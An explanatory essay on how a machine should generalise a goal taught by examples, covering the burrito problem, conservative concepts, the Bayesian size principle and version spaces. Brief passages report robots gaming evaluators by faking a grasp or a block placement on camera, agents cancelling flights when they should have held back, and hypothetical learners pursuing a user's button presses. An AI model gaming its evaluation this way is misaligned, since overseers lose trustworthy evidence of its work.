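# The size principle and how narrowly a machine should read a goal taught by examples

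## Teaching a goal by examples and the problem of breadth

Concept learning is working out from a few examples which things belong to a category. Children do it when they learn words. Machines do a version of it when engineers want a result they can recognise but cannot easily define, and so show the machine examples of it. Any few examples fit many categories, some much broader than the one the teacher had in mind. A machine that acts on a category that is too broad or too narrow can do harm while meeting the goal it learned.

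Roboticists often teach a goal by showing examples instead of writing a definition. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and someone normally has to write the formula for that reward by hand. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) describes a method that lets the user supply examples of successful outcomes instead. For opening a door, these are observations of the world with the door open. The user doesn't need to know how the robot could open it, and might even find the examples on the internet. With this method, a program learned to pick up a hammer and knock a nail into a board.

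A *concept* sorts things into members and non-members, and its *extension* is the set of its members. The teacher presents a *positive example* as a member and a *negative example* as a non-member. The *hypothesis space* is the set of concepts that the learner can consider. For example, in the model that *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) applies to a number-guessing game, the hypothesis space contains arithmetical rules such as "even numbers" and "primes", plus every interval between 1 and 100. A *goal concept* is the concept that the machine has to bring about an instance of.

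A few examples can't single out one concept because too many concepts fit them. Suppose that things differ only in three yes-or-no properties. There are then 2^3 = 8 kinds of thing, and since a concept can include or leave out each kind, there are 2^8 = 256 concepts. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* gives the general rule that n properties produce 2^n kinds and 2^(2^n) concepts. Now label five of the eight kinds. Each label halves the number of concepts that fit, so eight remain. For any of the three unlabelled kinds, four of the remaining concepts include it and four leave it out, so the labels give no information about it. The same holds for any number of properties, and the number of concepts grows quickly. In *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and 2^(2^65,536) ways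 of sorting them.

So a learner needs something besides the examples to generalise, either a restricted hypothesis space or a preference among the concepts in it. Machine-learning researchers call this *inductive bias*. Restricting the space is not enough by itself. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a space of 60 rules for sorting messages, each based on two of six properties. A hint that travel is one of the two properties cuts the 60 rules to 20, but for any new message, exactly a quarter of those 20 put it in group A, the same fraction as before the hint. More examples may not help either if they all leave the same ambiguity. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), language models given two, four or eight examples did worse when the examples fitted several rules than when they fitted only one. The gap generally widened as the number of examples rose.

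### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. An operator wants a capable AI system to make a burrito that is real, not just something that looks like one, and safe for a person to eat. The operator shows the system five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and the system must then make a sixth burrito. None of the ten examples is a poisoned burrito, and nobody mentions poison.

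Suppose the machine learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, something like "a rolled tortilla with a filling". The rule "a rolled tortilla with a filling and no botulinum toxin" separates them equally well but is longer, so the machine will leave out the toxin clause, however much it knows about toxins. It will then count a burrito full of botulinum toxin as a success.

The obvious repair is to add a negative example, such as a burrito poisoned with botulinum. The short rule no longer fits, so the learner has to add a clause. But that clause may not cover ricin, and after a second poisoned burrito rules out ricin, the rule may still admit radioactive iodine-131. The teacher has to think of each danger in advance and supply an example of it. A learner with something like human common sense might well generalize from two poisons to "poisonous", but the examples don't require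 it to.

A 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard has the same structure but higher stakes. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned as the emotional values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence built on it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard quoted the passage in *Reply to AIRisk* and said it showed more concern for drama than for truth. He argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

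Hibbard was right that machines could learn to tell a face from a drawing of one, and today's models do so easily. But that ability does not determine which of them the goal includes. Yudkowsky answers with a small training set in which three smiles are positive and frowns, cats, a boat and a car are negative. One concept groups molecular smiley faces with the smiles, and another groups them with the cats and the car. Both fit every label, so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns, even though the right one depends on what the people wanted.

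A modern language model has absorbed a bias from human writing that should make it far more likely than the networks of 2001 to read the examples as intended. It is hard to say how much more likely, because behaviour that a model learns in one narrow context sometimes spreads broadly to others and sometimes doesn't. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), earlier research had not systematically explained why.

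### How narrow is narrow enough

Yudkowsky's proposal is to ask for a different sort of rule. A *conservative concept* is one that is simple and also counts as few things as possible as members. Arbital illustrates it with a teacher who says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | Number of members | New numbers it admits |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinite | −1, 9^999 and all the rest |
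| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

"All odd numbers" is a simple rule, but it covers a very large set. The bare list of four numbers is the smallest concept that fits, but it isn't simple and can't be used to find a fifth. The two rules in between are the conservative ones. Even they involve a tradeoff between size and simplicity, since the primes form a smaller set but have a slightly more complicated description.

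Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same point with a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The smallest concept contains only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, and a system using it might report that it cannot make any new ones because it cannot copy an old one as precisely as it was scanned. They want a concept between these two, but they do not know exactly which one, or whether "conservative concepts" form a natural kind.

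An appropriately narrow goal concept must exclude harmful things that resemble the examples and include useful things that differ from them. If the examples are five burritos, any sixth will differ from them in its molecules and probably in its ingredients. The two requirements are in tension, and similarity to the examples alone cannot satisfy both. By most measures, a copy of the third burrito with a trace of ricin is more similar to the third burrito than a safe burrito with a different filling is.

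A learner can therefore err in two directions. It accepts things that the teacher would reject (false positives) if its concept is too broad, and rejects things that the teacher would accept (false negatives) if its concept is too narrow. For a program that only sorts photographs, either error is a wrong label. For a program that acts, one error can be much harder to correct than the other. If a program that fetches burritos has too broad a concept, it may serve a poisoned lunch, and the person may not be able to correct it afterward. If its concept is too narrow, it brings no lunch and reports this, and the person can respond by showing it another burrito.

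Recent writing on AI agents (programs that act through software tools) relies on the same asymmetry. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's misstatement, which someone can correct, with a deleted record or a committed payment. Under a specification of model behaviour in *SIGMA* (2026), a language model should accept a worse expected outcome for less variance when the consequences may be irreversible, on the grounds that missed opportunities usually recur.

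Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of C, a wrong refusal causes a loss of c, and the thing in question belongs to the concept with probability p. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C and refusing has an expected loss of pc, so acting is better only when p exceeds C/(C + c). With equal losses, the threshold is one half. A commenter on the Arbital page suggested weighting false positives a hundred times more heavily than false negatives, which raises the threshold to 100/101, or about 99%.

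The same commenter thought conservatism was roughly this penalty plus a term favouring simplicity, but this does not solve the burrito problem.

The rules with and without the toxin clause both make no errors on the ten training objects, so even a hundredfold penalty on errors is zero for both. The penalty only affects mistakes that the training data can expose, and the poisoned burrito is not in the data. A related reply on the page argues that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the teacher does not know about, so the learner has to stay very close to what the teacher approved.

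A machine that always declines is safe but useless, so refusing too often is also an error. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent should carry out one version and hold back from the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero on the pairs. The study tested 17 models from the first half of 2026 and earlier, which stronger models have since overtaken. They averaged 80.6% on the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% on those they should have declined, and the best model got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Several models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The tasks were given as written instructions rather than examples, but the models erred more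 often by acting when they should have held back, which is the more harmful mistake.

If a machine can ask a person when it is unsure, holding back takes only a moment of that person's time. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tells its models to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and otherwise to read it neither too literally nor with too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when some errors are irreversible. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations. The burrito with a trace of ricin is a difficult case for that assumption, because it closely resembles a safe burrito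 unless the measure of similarity gives poison a great deal of weight.

### Burritos and pictures of burritos

A machine observes burritos only through its sensors, which give it camera pixels and perhaps a weight from a scale or a signal when someone presses a button. Two burritos can cause identical images although only one is poisonous, so no concept defined over images can separate them, however narrow it is. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of the images, as the machine's model of the world represents them.

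Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to put food in a room. It learns from the readings of a camera and a scale, and from a person who presses a button when food is there. A fake sandwich that has the right weight and looks real on camera and to the person would produce the same readings as a real one. Asking for a more typical case does not help, because the fake's readings are typical too.

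Robots have made a task look done without doing it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of video clips. It instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers added thick lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. In a comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Paul Christiano relayed a similar story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot had positioned a block so that its cameras showed the block in a slot when it was actually far away. Christiano recalled that adding data on the robot's joint positions fixed the problem. Both fixes provided better evidence about the scene, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that increasingly elaborate sensors will keep up with highly capable systems.

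Telling the machine to learn about causes still leaves open which cause it should learn about. In an example from Arbital, one user waves strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam while a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The goal "strawberries" fits the training cases, but so does "events that make the second user press the button". A machine with the second goal could pursue it by studying that user's psychology.

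Stuart Armstrong, interviewed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, is more hopeful. Armstrong grants that if a machine trains on videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" will always fit the data best. But a machine with a good model of the world should rank "happy people" close behind, and well ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong strongly believes this but says it is not proven. If it is correct, the concept the teacher meant is at least among the leading candidates, and the learner needs a principled way to choose between them.

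The *size principle*, from Bayesian models of concept learning, is one proposed remedy. It assumes that the teacher drew the examples at random from the members of the true concept. Under that assumption, the probability of a smaller concept that contains all the examples, relative to a larger one that also does, grows exponentially with the number of examples. In an illustration from *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, the principle favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" when the examples are 2 and 8. Given five wholesome burritos, it would likewise favour a concept that excludes poisoned burritos over a larger one that includes them, even if nobody had mentioned poison.

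## How the size principle works

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. For a candidate concept h and a set of examples X, it is:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gave concept h before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the teacher would have shown exactly these examples if h were the true concept. P(h | X) is the *posterior*, the probability of h after the learner has seen the examples. The sum in the denominator runs over every concept h′ in the hypothesis space and makes the posteriors add up to one. It cancels when the learner compares two concepts, so their posterior odds are their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods.

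In his doctoral thesis in cognitive science, *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, Tenenbaum (1999) combined this rule with an assumption about how the teacher picks examples. The size principle follows from that assumption.

### Two ways to come by an example

Suppose the teacher has a concept in mind, picks one of its members at random, and shows it to the learner. This is *strong sampling*. If the concept has |h| members and each is equally likely to come up, any particular member has probability 1/|h|. If the teacher makes n independent draws and may draw the same member twice, the probabilities multiply:

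P(X | h) = 1/|h|^n if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

A broad concept spreads the same total probability over more members, so each member gets less. The size principle is that when two concepts both contain all n examples, the likelihood of the smaller one is higher by the ratio of their sizes, raised to the power n.

Under *weak sampling*, a process picks objects without regard to the concept, and the teacher only labels them. A child who points at things and asks "is that a dog?" gets examples this way. If the process picks object x with probability q(x), the likelihood of seeing x with the label "yes" is q(x) for every concept that contains x and 0 for the rest. Since q(x) doesn't depend on the concept, it cancels, and the examples leave the odds between any two consistent concepts unchanged. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook chapter based on the thesis,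 explains the difference in terms of surprise. If a random number generator produces four powers of two in a row and a program merely labels them "yes", the generator's output is surprising, but it is not evidence about the program's rule.

Real lessons can mix the two kinds of sampling, but the pure cases are easier to calculate.

### Sixteen, eight, two and sixty-four

In Tenenbaum's number game, a computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100, and the learner sees a few accepted numbers chosen at random. Suppose they are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" fits and has six members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). "Even numbers" also fits and has 50. Each example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8.3. After four examples the factor is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800.

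If the concept were the even numbers, the four numbers would be a *suspicious coincidence*, a run of examples from one small subclass that a random draw from the broader class would rarely produce. The program could have shown 10, 38 or 92 but did not.

One example narrows the choice much less, because a factor of 8.3 is modest and many other rules contain 16. The table compares seven of them using Bayes' rule with equal priors.

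| Rule | Members up to 100 | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of four | 3 | 43% | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 22% | 99.98% |
| Squares | 10 | 13% | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 13% | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 5% | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 3% | 0.02% |
| All numbers | 100 | 1% | 0.001% |

After the first example, the most probable rule is wrong, and its probability is less than half. The number 2, a later example, rules out four of the seven rules by logic alone, without any assumption about sampling. Three rules remain, and only the size principle separates powers of two from the others.

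The learner can judge a new number without committing to one rule, by adding up the posteriors of all the rules that include the number. This is called *hypothesis averaging*. After 16 alone, 36 has a 35% probability of belonging to the concept because, like 16, it is a square, ends in 6, and is a multiple of four. The probability for 32 is 31%. After all four examples, 32 is practically certain to belong, and the probability for 36 has fallen to 0.02%. So the same calculation gives vague judgments, rather like judgments of similarity, when many rules are still plausible, and nearly all-or-nothing judgments when one rule is much more probable than the rest.

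Under weak sampling, by contrast, powers of two, even numbers and all numbers would keep equal weight, and Murphy calculates that 88 would then have a probability of 2/3 and 87 a probability of 1/3. A hundred more examples that were powers of two would not change either probability.

The averaging sharpens faster when the next-smallest hypothesis is much larger than the smallest. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum contrasts the powers of two with the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, which satisfy no simple arithmetical rule. The candidates here are intervals. "Numbers from 16 to 23" has eight members and "numbers from 15 to 24" has ten, so four examples favour the first by only (10/8)^4, or 2.4 to 1. Four examples, which are plenty when the nearest rival is eight times larger, are not nearly enough when it is only 25% larger. Dozens of intervals therefore keep some of the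 probability, and a number just outside the range remains a reasonable guess.

### Why the learner doesn't just memorise

The examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, which illustrated conservative concepts earlier, raise a problem because nobody can draw at random from an infinite set with equal chances. So suppose again that the numbers stop at 100. The teacher's three negative examples (4, 14 and 28) don't help to choose between the four rules, because all four already exclude them.

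| Rule | Members | Likelihood of the four examples | Relative to the primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | 1/6,250,000 | 2,600 times lower |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1/6,561 | 2.7 times lower |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1/2,401 | the same |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1/256 | 9.4 times higher |

The size principle heavily penalises "odd numbers", at the top of the table, as one would hope. But it also ranks the bare list of examples above the primes by 9.4 to 1. A learner that used likelihood alone would memorise its examples and reject every other number. More examples don't solve this problem. If the teacher next shows 7, the list of four is ruled out, but a list of all five examples beats the primes by (7/5)^5, or 5.4 to 1.

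Only the prior prevents memorisation. It has to favour the primes over the list by more than 9.4 to 1, and it should, because there are 3,921,225 different lists of four numbers up to 100. If the learner gives all those lists together the same prior as "primes from 3 to 19", each list gets about a four-millionth of that, and the odds favour the primes by about 418,000 to 1, even after counting the list's higher likelihood. This protection works for concepts of any size. As long as the n examples are all different, a list's likelihood is at most (N/n)^n times that of a concept with N members, and at least that many lists share the prior.

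The same reasoning eliminates rules with arbitrary exceptions. "Powers of two except 32" has five members instead of six, so the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour it over "powers of two" by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. But Murphy calls it "conceptually unnatural", and a learner that starts out even slightly sceptical of such rules will reject it.

The size principle differs from a preference for simple rules, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because people call both Occam's razor. A concept's size is how many things it includes, while its simplicity depends on how short its description is. The two preferences often conflict, as they do for "odd numbers" and the bare list. Size affects the likelihood, so its effect grows with every example, whereas simplicity usually affects the prior, which stays fixed.

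In the fuller model of the number game that Murphy describes, 40 mathematical rules share two-thirds of the prior probability and 5,050 intervals share the rest. If each group's share is split evenly, any one rule has about 250 times the prior probability of any one interval. After the single example 16, the interval that contains only 16 has six times the likelihood of "powers of two", but "powers of two" is still about 42 times as probable.

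The model in Sanjana and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* predicts which mammals can catch a disease from examples of mammals that have it. Each hypothesis is a group of similar species or a union of up to three such groups. The prior is higher for hypotheses with fewer groups, and the likelihood is higher for hypotheses with fewer species. These conflict by design, because one large group can always cover the examples, but so can a few single-species groups. Suppose the prior drops ninefold for each extra group, and the examples are a chimp and a squirrel. A single group of six species that includes both then ties with "chimps and squirrels only", because the pair's likelihood is (6/2)^2 = 9 times higher. A third example, another chimp, makes the pair three times as probable as the larger group.

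Learning a conservative concept, in Yudkowsky's sense, requires both the prior, which keeps the learner from memorising its examples, and the size principle, which keeps it from choosing a needlessly broad rule.

The prior also reflects knowledge of the subject. Murphy's example is the set 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. Someone who takes the numbers to follow an arithmetical rule will think 400 likely to belong and 1183 unlikely. Someone who takes them to be healthy cholesterol levels will think the reverse. Both have applied the size principle correctly, and it can't settle which of them is right.

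### Intervals and rectangles

For measurements on a continuous scale, a simple formula gives the effect of size. Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* considers how to learn the healthy range of a measurement such as cholesterol from healthy patients only. Suppose a doctor has n readings, with a distance r between the lowest and the highest, and wants to know the probability that a reading at distance d above the highest is also healthy. Murphy sets out the full derivation, which goes as follows.

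1. The healthy range is an interval of unknown length s. Under strong sampling the likelihood is 1/s^n, with length playing the part of the number of members.
2. The doctor has no idea how wide the range is or where it lies. All positions get equal weight, and a length s gets a prior proportional to 1/s. This prior is *scale-free*: lengths from 1 to 10 get the same total weight as lengths from 10 to 100, so the choice of units makes no difference.
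3. An interval that covers all the readings must be at least r long. One of length s can slide a distance s − r before a reading falls outside it. Intervals of length s therefore have a combined weight of (s − r)/s^(n+1).
4. Integrating this over every s from r upward gives a total weight of 1/(n(n − 1)r^(n−1)).
5. The intervals that also contain the new reading are the ones that cover a range of r + d. Their total weight is the same expression with r + d in place of r.
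6. Hypothesis averaging divides the second total by the first. Everything cancels except (r/(r + d))^(n−1), so

P(new reading is healthy) = (1 + d/r)^−(n−1).

The formula needs at least two different readings because a single reading gives no information about the scale. A reading inside the observed range has d = 0 and probability 1.

Suppose the healthy readings run from 180 to 200 and the new one is 210. Then d/r is one half. With two patients, the probability that 210 is healthy is 67%. With four patients it is 30%, and with twelve it is about 1%, even though the range of the readings hasn't changed. The probability falls because each additional healthy patient could have had a reading above 200, and none did. If the four readings had run from 160 to 200, the probability for 210 would be 51%, since readings that vary more suggest a wider healthy range.

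Weak sampling produces neither effect. It also needs a different prior here, because without the factor 1/s^n nothing reduces the weight of very long intervals. If the prior falls off exponentially with an expected length σ, the probability is e^(−d/σ), which doesn't depend on n or r. With σ = 20, the reading of 210 gets a probability of 61% whether there have been four patients or four thousand.

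With two measurements, say cholesterol and insulin, the concept becomes a rectangle with one healthy range along each side. The size is now the area, and the two sides separate, so the probabilities multiply:

P(new patient is healthy) = [1 / ((1 + d₁/r₁)(1 + d₂/r₂))]^(n−1).

A learner is shown four patients whose cholesterol varies by 40 units and whose insulin varies by 10. A new patient whose cholesterol alone is 10 units outside the examples' range has a 51% probability of belonging to the same category. The probability is 12.5% if only insulin is 10 units outside its range, and 6% if both are. The learner generalises further on the measurement that varies more among the examples, even though no one has told it which measurement matters.

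The size principle can help or hurt when a task is specified by examples. If the five burritos contain only traces of any toxin, the formula makes a toxic sixth burrito very improbable. But if they also happen to weigh between 300 and 310 grams, it gives a 320-gram burrito a probability of only 1/16. The operator cares about toxins but not at all about weight. To avoid this error, the machine needs either a prior that treats weight as unimportant or a more varied set of burritos.

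### From examples to a task

Engineers have built the size principle into robot learning. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) infers the rules of a task from people's demonstrations. Each candidate specification is a list of conditions: what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must happen in a certain order. Each extra condition that a demonstration satisfies doubles the demonstration's likelihood under that specification, because an arbitrary run is assumed to satisfy the condition half the time. In a simulated task of visiting four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats, this likelihood recovered the complete specification better than one that only checked whether each demonstration was consistent with the specification. The consistency check gave more weight to simple, uninformative rules that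 every demonstration satisfied.

Other methods estimate more directly how easily a rule could hold by accident. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) compares how often the demonstrator satisfies a rule with how often random actions would. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, its program inferred that a robot that has been in water must dry off before recharging. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) scores a rule about arranging objects by the probability that an arrangement would satisfy it unintentionally. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot watches someone put down a mug. The conditions "on the coaster" and "upright" get a lot of weight if they exclude most of the easy ways to put a mug down, and little otherwise.

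The general argument for specifying tasks this way has four premises:

1. The teacher draws the examples from the intended concept, as strong sampling assumes.
2. The intended boundary is among the learner's hypotheses, and any rival that lets in dangerous extras is much larger.
3. The learner really does weigh concepts by size.
4. The resulting concept stays safe when a planner searches it for something to bring about.

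If all four hold, a few good examples are enough to exclude dangers that nobody thought to mention.

Shah and colleagues' table-setting experiment shows how the first premise can fail. Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table, and the true rules fixed the order of only two plates and a bowl. Under one choice of prior, the specification the learner rated most probable also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People had placed them in that order in 67 demonstrations, presumably out of habit. The demonstrations were all acceptable, but they weren't a random sample of the acceptable ways to set a table.

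The second premise depends on how much larger the short burrito rule is than the rule with the toxin clause. Suppose the short rule is R times as large and, because it is simpler, K times as probable in the prior. After n examples, the longer rule is more probable if R^n exceeds K, so n must exceed log K / log R. If the toxin clause adds 20 bits to the description and each bit halves the prior, K is about a million. The operator then needs seven burritos if R is 10, but nearly 1,400 if R is 1.01.

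Hypothesis averaging lowers the requirement somewhat. Suppose false positives carry a hundredfold penalty, so the machine acts only when the probability of success is above 99%. After five burritos with R = 10, the short rule is still favored by about 10 to 1, so a poisoned burrito has a 91% chance of counting as a success. That is below the threshold, so the machine does not make it. The machine can still make a wholesome burrito, because it fits both rules.

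The robot learners above satisfy the third premise because their designers wrote size, or something close to it, into the likelihood. A neural network trained to label examples has no such explicit term and would have to learn the preference from its training.

The fourth premise is needed because the size principle is about random draws, whereas a planner looks for the member that is cheapest or easiest to produce. Suppose one burrito in a million that fits the concept is poisonous. Removing it changes the size of the concept by a factor of only 1.000001, so it would take about 690,000 wholesome examples to shift the odds by a factor of 2 towards the smaller concept. A random draw from the original concept would almost never be harmful, but a planner that minimises cost will pick the poisonous burrito every time if it is the cheapest to make.

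## Version spaces and the most specific rule that fits

In an older way of learning from examples, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples and discards the rest. The method uses no probabilities and assumes nothing about how the teacher chose the examples. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, called the set of remaining hypotheses the *version space*. Mitchell developed the method for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

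A version space is usually too big to write out, so the learner stores only its two boundaries. One rule is more general than another if it includes everything the other includes. The *specific boundary* holds the narrowest rules that fit the examples, and the *general boundary* holds the broadest. Every other rule that fits lies between them.

### Candidate elimination on a table of burritos

Suppose a machine describes a burrito by four features: wrapper (tortilla or paper), filling (bean, beef or chicken), temperature (hot or cold) and toxin (none, botulinum or ricin). There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 kinds of burrito. A rule fixes each feature at one value or leaves it open, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 rules, plus one that matches no burrito. In lecture slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, Mitchell (1997) uses rules of the same form in an example where a learner works out on which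 days someone enjoys a sport.

*Candidate elimination* updates both boundaries after each example. If a positive example falls outside a rule on the specific boundary, the learner widens that rule just enough to include it. If a negative example falls inside a rule on the general boundary, the learner narrows that rule just enough to exclude it, and keeps only the narrowed versions that still cover a rule on the specific boundary. It drops any contradicted rule that it can't repair this way.

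| Example | Member? | Most specific rule | Most general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | nothing | anything |
| Tortilla, bean, hot, no toxin | yes | exactly this kind | anything |
| Tortilla, beef, hot, no toxin | yes | tortilla, hot, no toxin | anything |
| Paper, bean, hot, no toxin | no | tortilla, hot, no toxin | tortilla |
| Tortilla, beef, hot, botulinum | no | tortilla, hot, no toxin | tortilla, no toxin |

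Two rules are left at the end, and they disagree only about cold burritos, so the learner can work out what to ask next. If the teacher labels one cold burrito that has a tortilla and no toxin, only one rule remains.

The botulinum example also ruled out ricin, which the negative examples in the original burrito problem failed to do. This happened because the designer chose features that don't allow a rule like "anything but botulinum", so the learner can exclude one poison only by fixing the toxin feature at "none".

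Positive examples alone never lower the general boundary. The rule "anything" includes every burrito, so no positive example can contradict it. After ten thousand wholesome burritos, the learner would still keep both that rule and "tortilla, with or without toxin."

### Three ways to judge a new burrito

Take the learner after its two positive examples, before it has seen any negative ones. Eight rules fit, because wrapper, temperature and toxin can each be fixed or open. The learner could judge a new burrito in at least three ways:

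- It could apply the most specific rule and reject everything outside it.
- It could take a unanimous vote, accepting what all eight rules include, rejecting what none of them includes, and otherwise answering "don't know".
- It could average over the eight rules, weighting them by the size principle.

The averages below start from equal priors. The last column assumes five positive examples that are all hot, toxin-free and in tortillas.

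| New burrito | Most specific rule | Unanimous vote | Average after 2 | Average after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortilla, chicken, hot, no toxin | accept | accept | 100% | 100% |
| Tortilla, bean, cold, no toxin | reject | don't know | 20% | 3% |
| Tortilla, beef, hot, botulinum | reject | don't know | 10% | 0.4% |

The percentages come from the sizes of the rules. A rule that leaves toxin open is three times as large as the same rule with toxin fixed, so the odds in favour of fixing it are 3^n to 1 after n examples, which is 9 to 1 after two burritos and 243 to 1 after five. Temperature has only two values, so the odds in favour of fixing it grow as 2^n. Under weak sampling, all eight rules would keep equal weight and the probability for the poisoned burrito would stay at 50%.

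All three methods accept the chicken burrito, although the learner has never seen chicken. After examples with bean and beef, the narrowest available rule allows any filling, because no rule covers just "bean or beef". So even the most specific rule generalises, and how far depends on the hypothesis space.

With only positive examples, the vote can never reject anything, because the rule "anything" accepts every case. The vote differs from the most specific rule only in doubtful cases, where it returns "don't know" instead of "no". That matters if the machine can ask a person, since it can ask whenever the result is "don't know".

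### A guarantee that needs no random sampling

The most specific rule can guarantee no false positives however the teacher chose the examples, even if the teacher was trying to mislead the learner. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof for the *closure algorithm*, which accepts an object only if every hypothesis that fits the examples includes it. If the true concept is in the hypothesis space and the labels are correct, the true concept is always one of the hypotheses that fit, so it includes every object the algorithm accepts.

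A unanimous yes has this guarantee in any hypothesis space that contains the truth. The most specific rule also has it when the space is *intersection-closed*, meaning that the overlap of any group of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis. The overlap of all the hypotheses that fit the examples is then the single narrowest rule. The burrito rules are intersection-closed, and so are rectangles. But a learner whose only hypotheses are "bean or beef" and "bean or chicken" has no single narrowest rule after one bean burrito, because both fit and neither is narrower than the other. If it picks "bean or beef" and the truth is "bean or chicken", it will wrongly accept beef.

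*PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) points out that negative examples do not affect the closure algorithm's result in intersection-closed spaces. The last two rows of the candidate-elimination table show this, because the most specific rule stayed the same.

Random sampling limits the opposite error, in which the rule misses true members. Suppose the concept is an interval, such as the range of healthy cholesterol levels, and the teacher draws n healthy patients at random. The next healthy patient falls outside the observed range only if their reading is the lowest or highest of all n + 1, which has probability 2/(n + 1). With five examples the rule misses a third of the members on average, and with 99 it misses 2%. Hanneke's theorem covers every intersection-closed space of finite *VC dimension* d, the largest number of objects that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It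 bounds the expected error by (21d + 34)/n. For intervals d is 2, so the bound is 76/n, which is much larger than 2/(n + 1) but holds for any distribution the examples come from. Without random sampling there is no such bound, and if all five burritos came from one restaurant, the rule might miss nearly every other burrito.

The guarantee also holds when something searches the accepted set for the member that is easiest to reach, because whatever it finds will be a true member. *PAC Learning with Improvements* uses this property in a setting where the things being classified can change themselves to be accepted.

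### What the size principle adds

The most specific rule is already safe, but the sizes of the hypotheses also justify choosing it. In his slides, Mitchell complains that the rule can't show whether the concept has been learned, can't detect contradictory data, and picks the narrowest hypothesis for no stated reason. Under strong sampling, the smallest hypothesis that fits has the highest likelihood, which is a reason to pick it. Tenenbaum notes that the size-weighted average converges on this hypothesis as examples accumulate.

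Averaging is more useful when there are few examples. With healthy readings between 180 and 200, the most specific rule stops at 200 no matter how many patients have been seen. A learner that averages, and accepts any reading at least 50% likely to belong, would go up to 220 after two patients, about 205 after four and about 201 after twelve. People also go beyond their examples when they have only a few, so the most specific rule describes their behavior poorly.

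When the hypotheses are simple ranges, though, the size principle adds almost nothing to what a cautious machine may do. At the 99% threshold that goes with a hundredfold penalty on false positives, the average reaches 200.2 after two patients instead of 200, and further patients bring it closer to 200. The principle can still help the machine decide which doubtful case to ask about, since "cold" is twice as likely to be acceptable as "botulinum" after two burritos.

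The size principle contributes more in rich hypothesis spaces, where the most specific rule is useless for generalizing. Mitchell considers a learner whose space contains every possible set of objects. Its most specific rule is the list of positive examples, and its most general rule is everything except the negative examples. A prior combined with the size principle can still prefer "primes from 3 to 19" to the list. But that preference depends on assumptions about how the teacher chose the examples and which concepts are natural, so it can let in a non-member that the most specific rule would have excluded.

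### What positive examples can't teach

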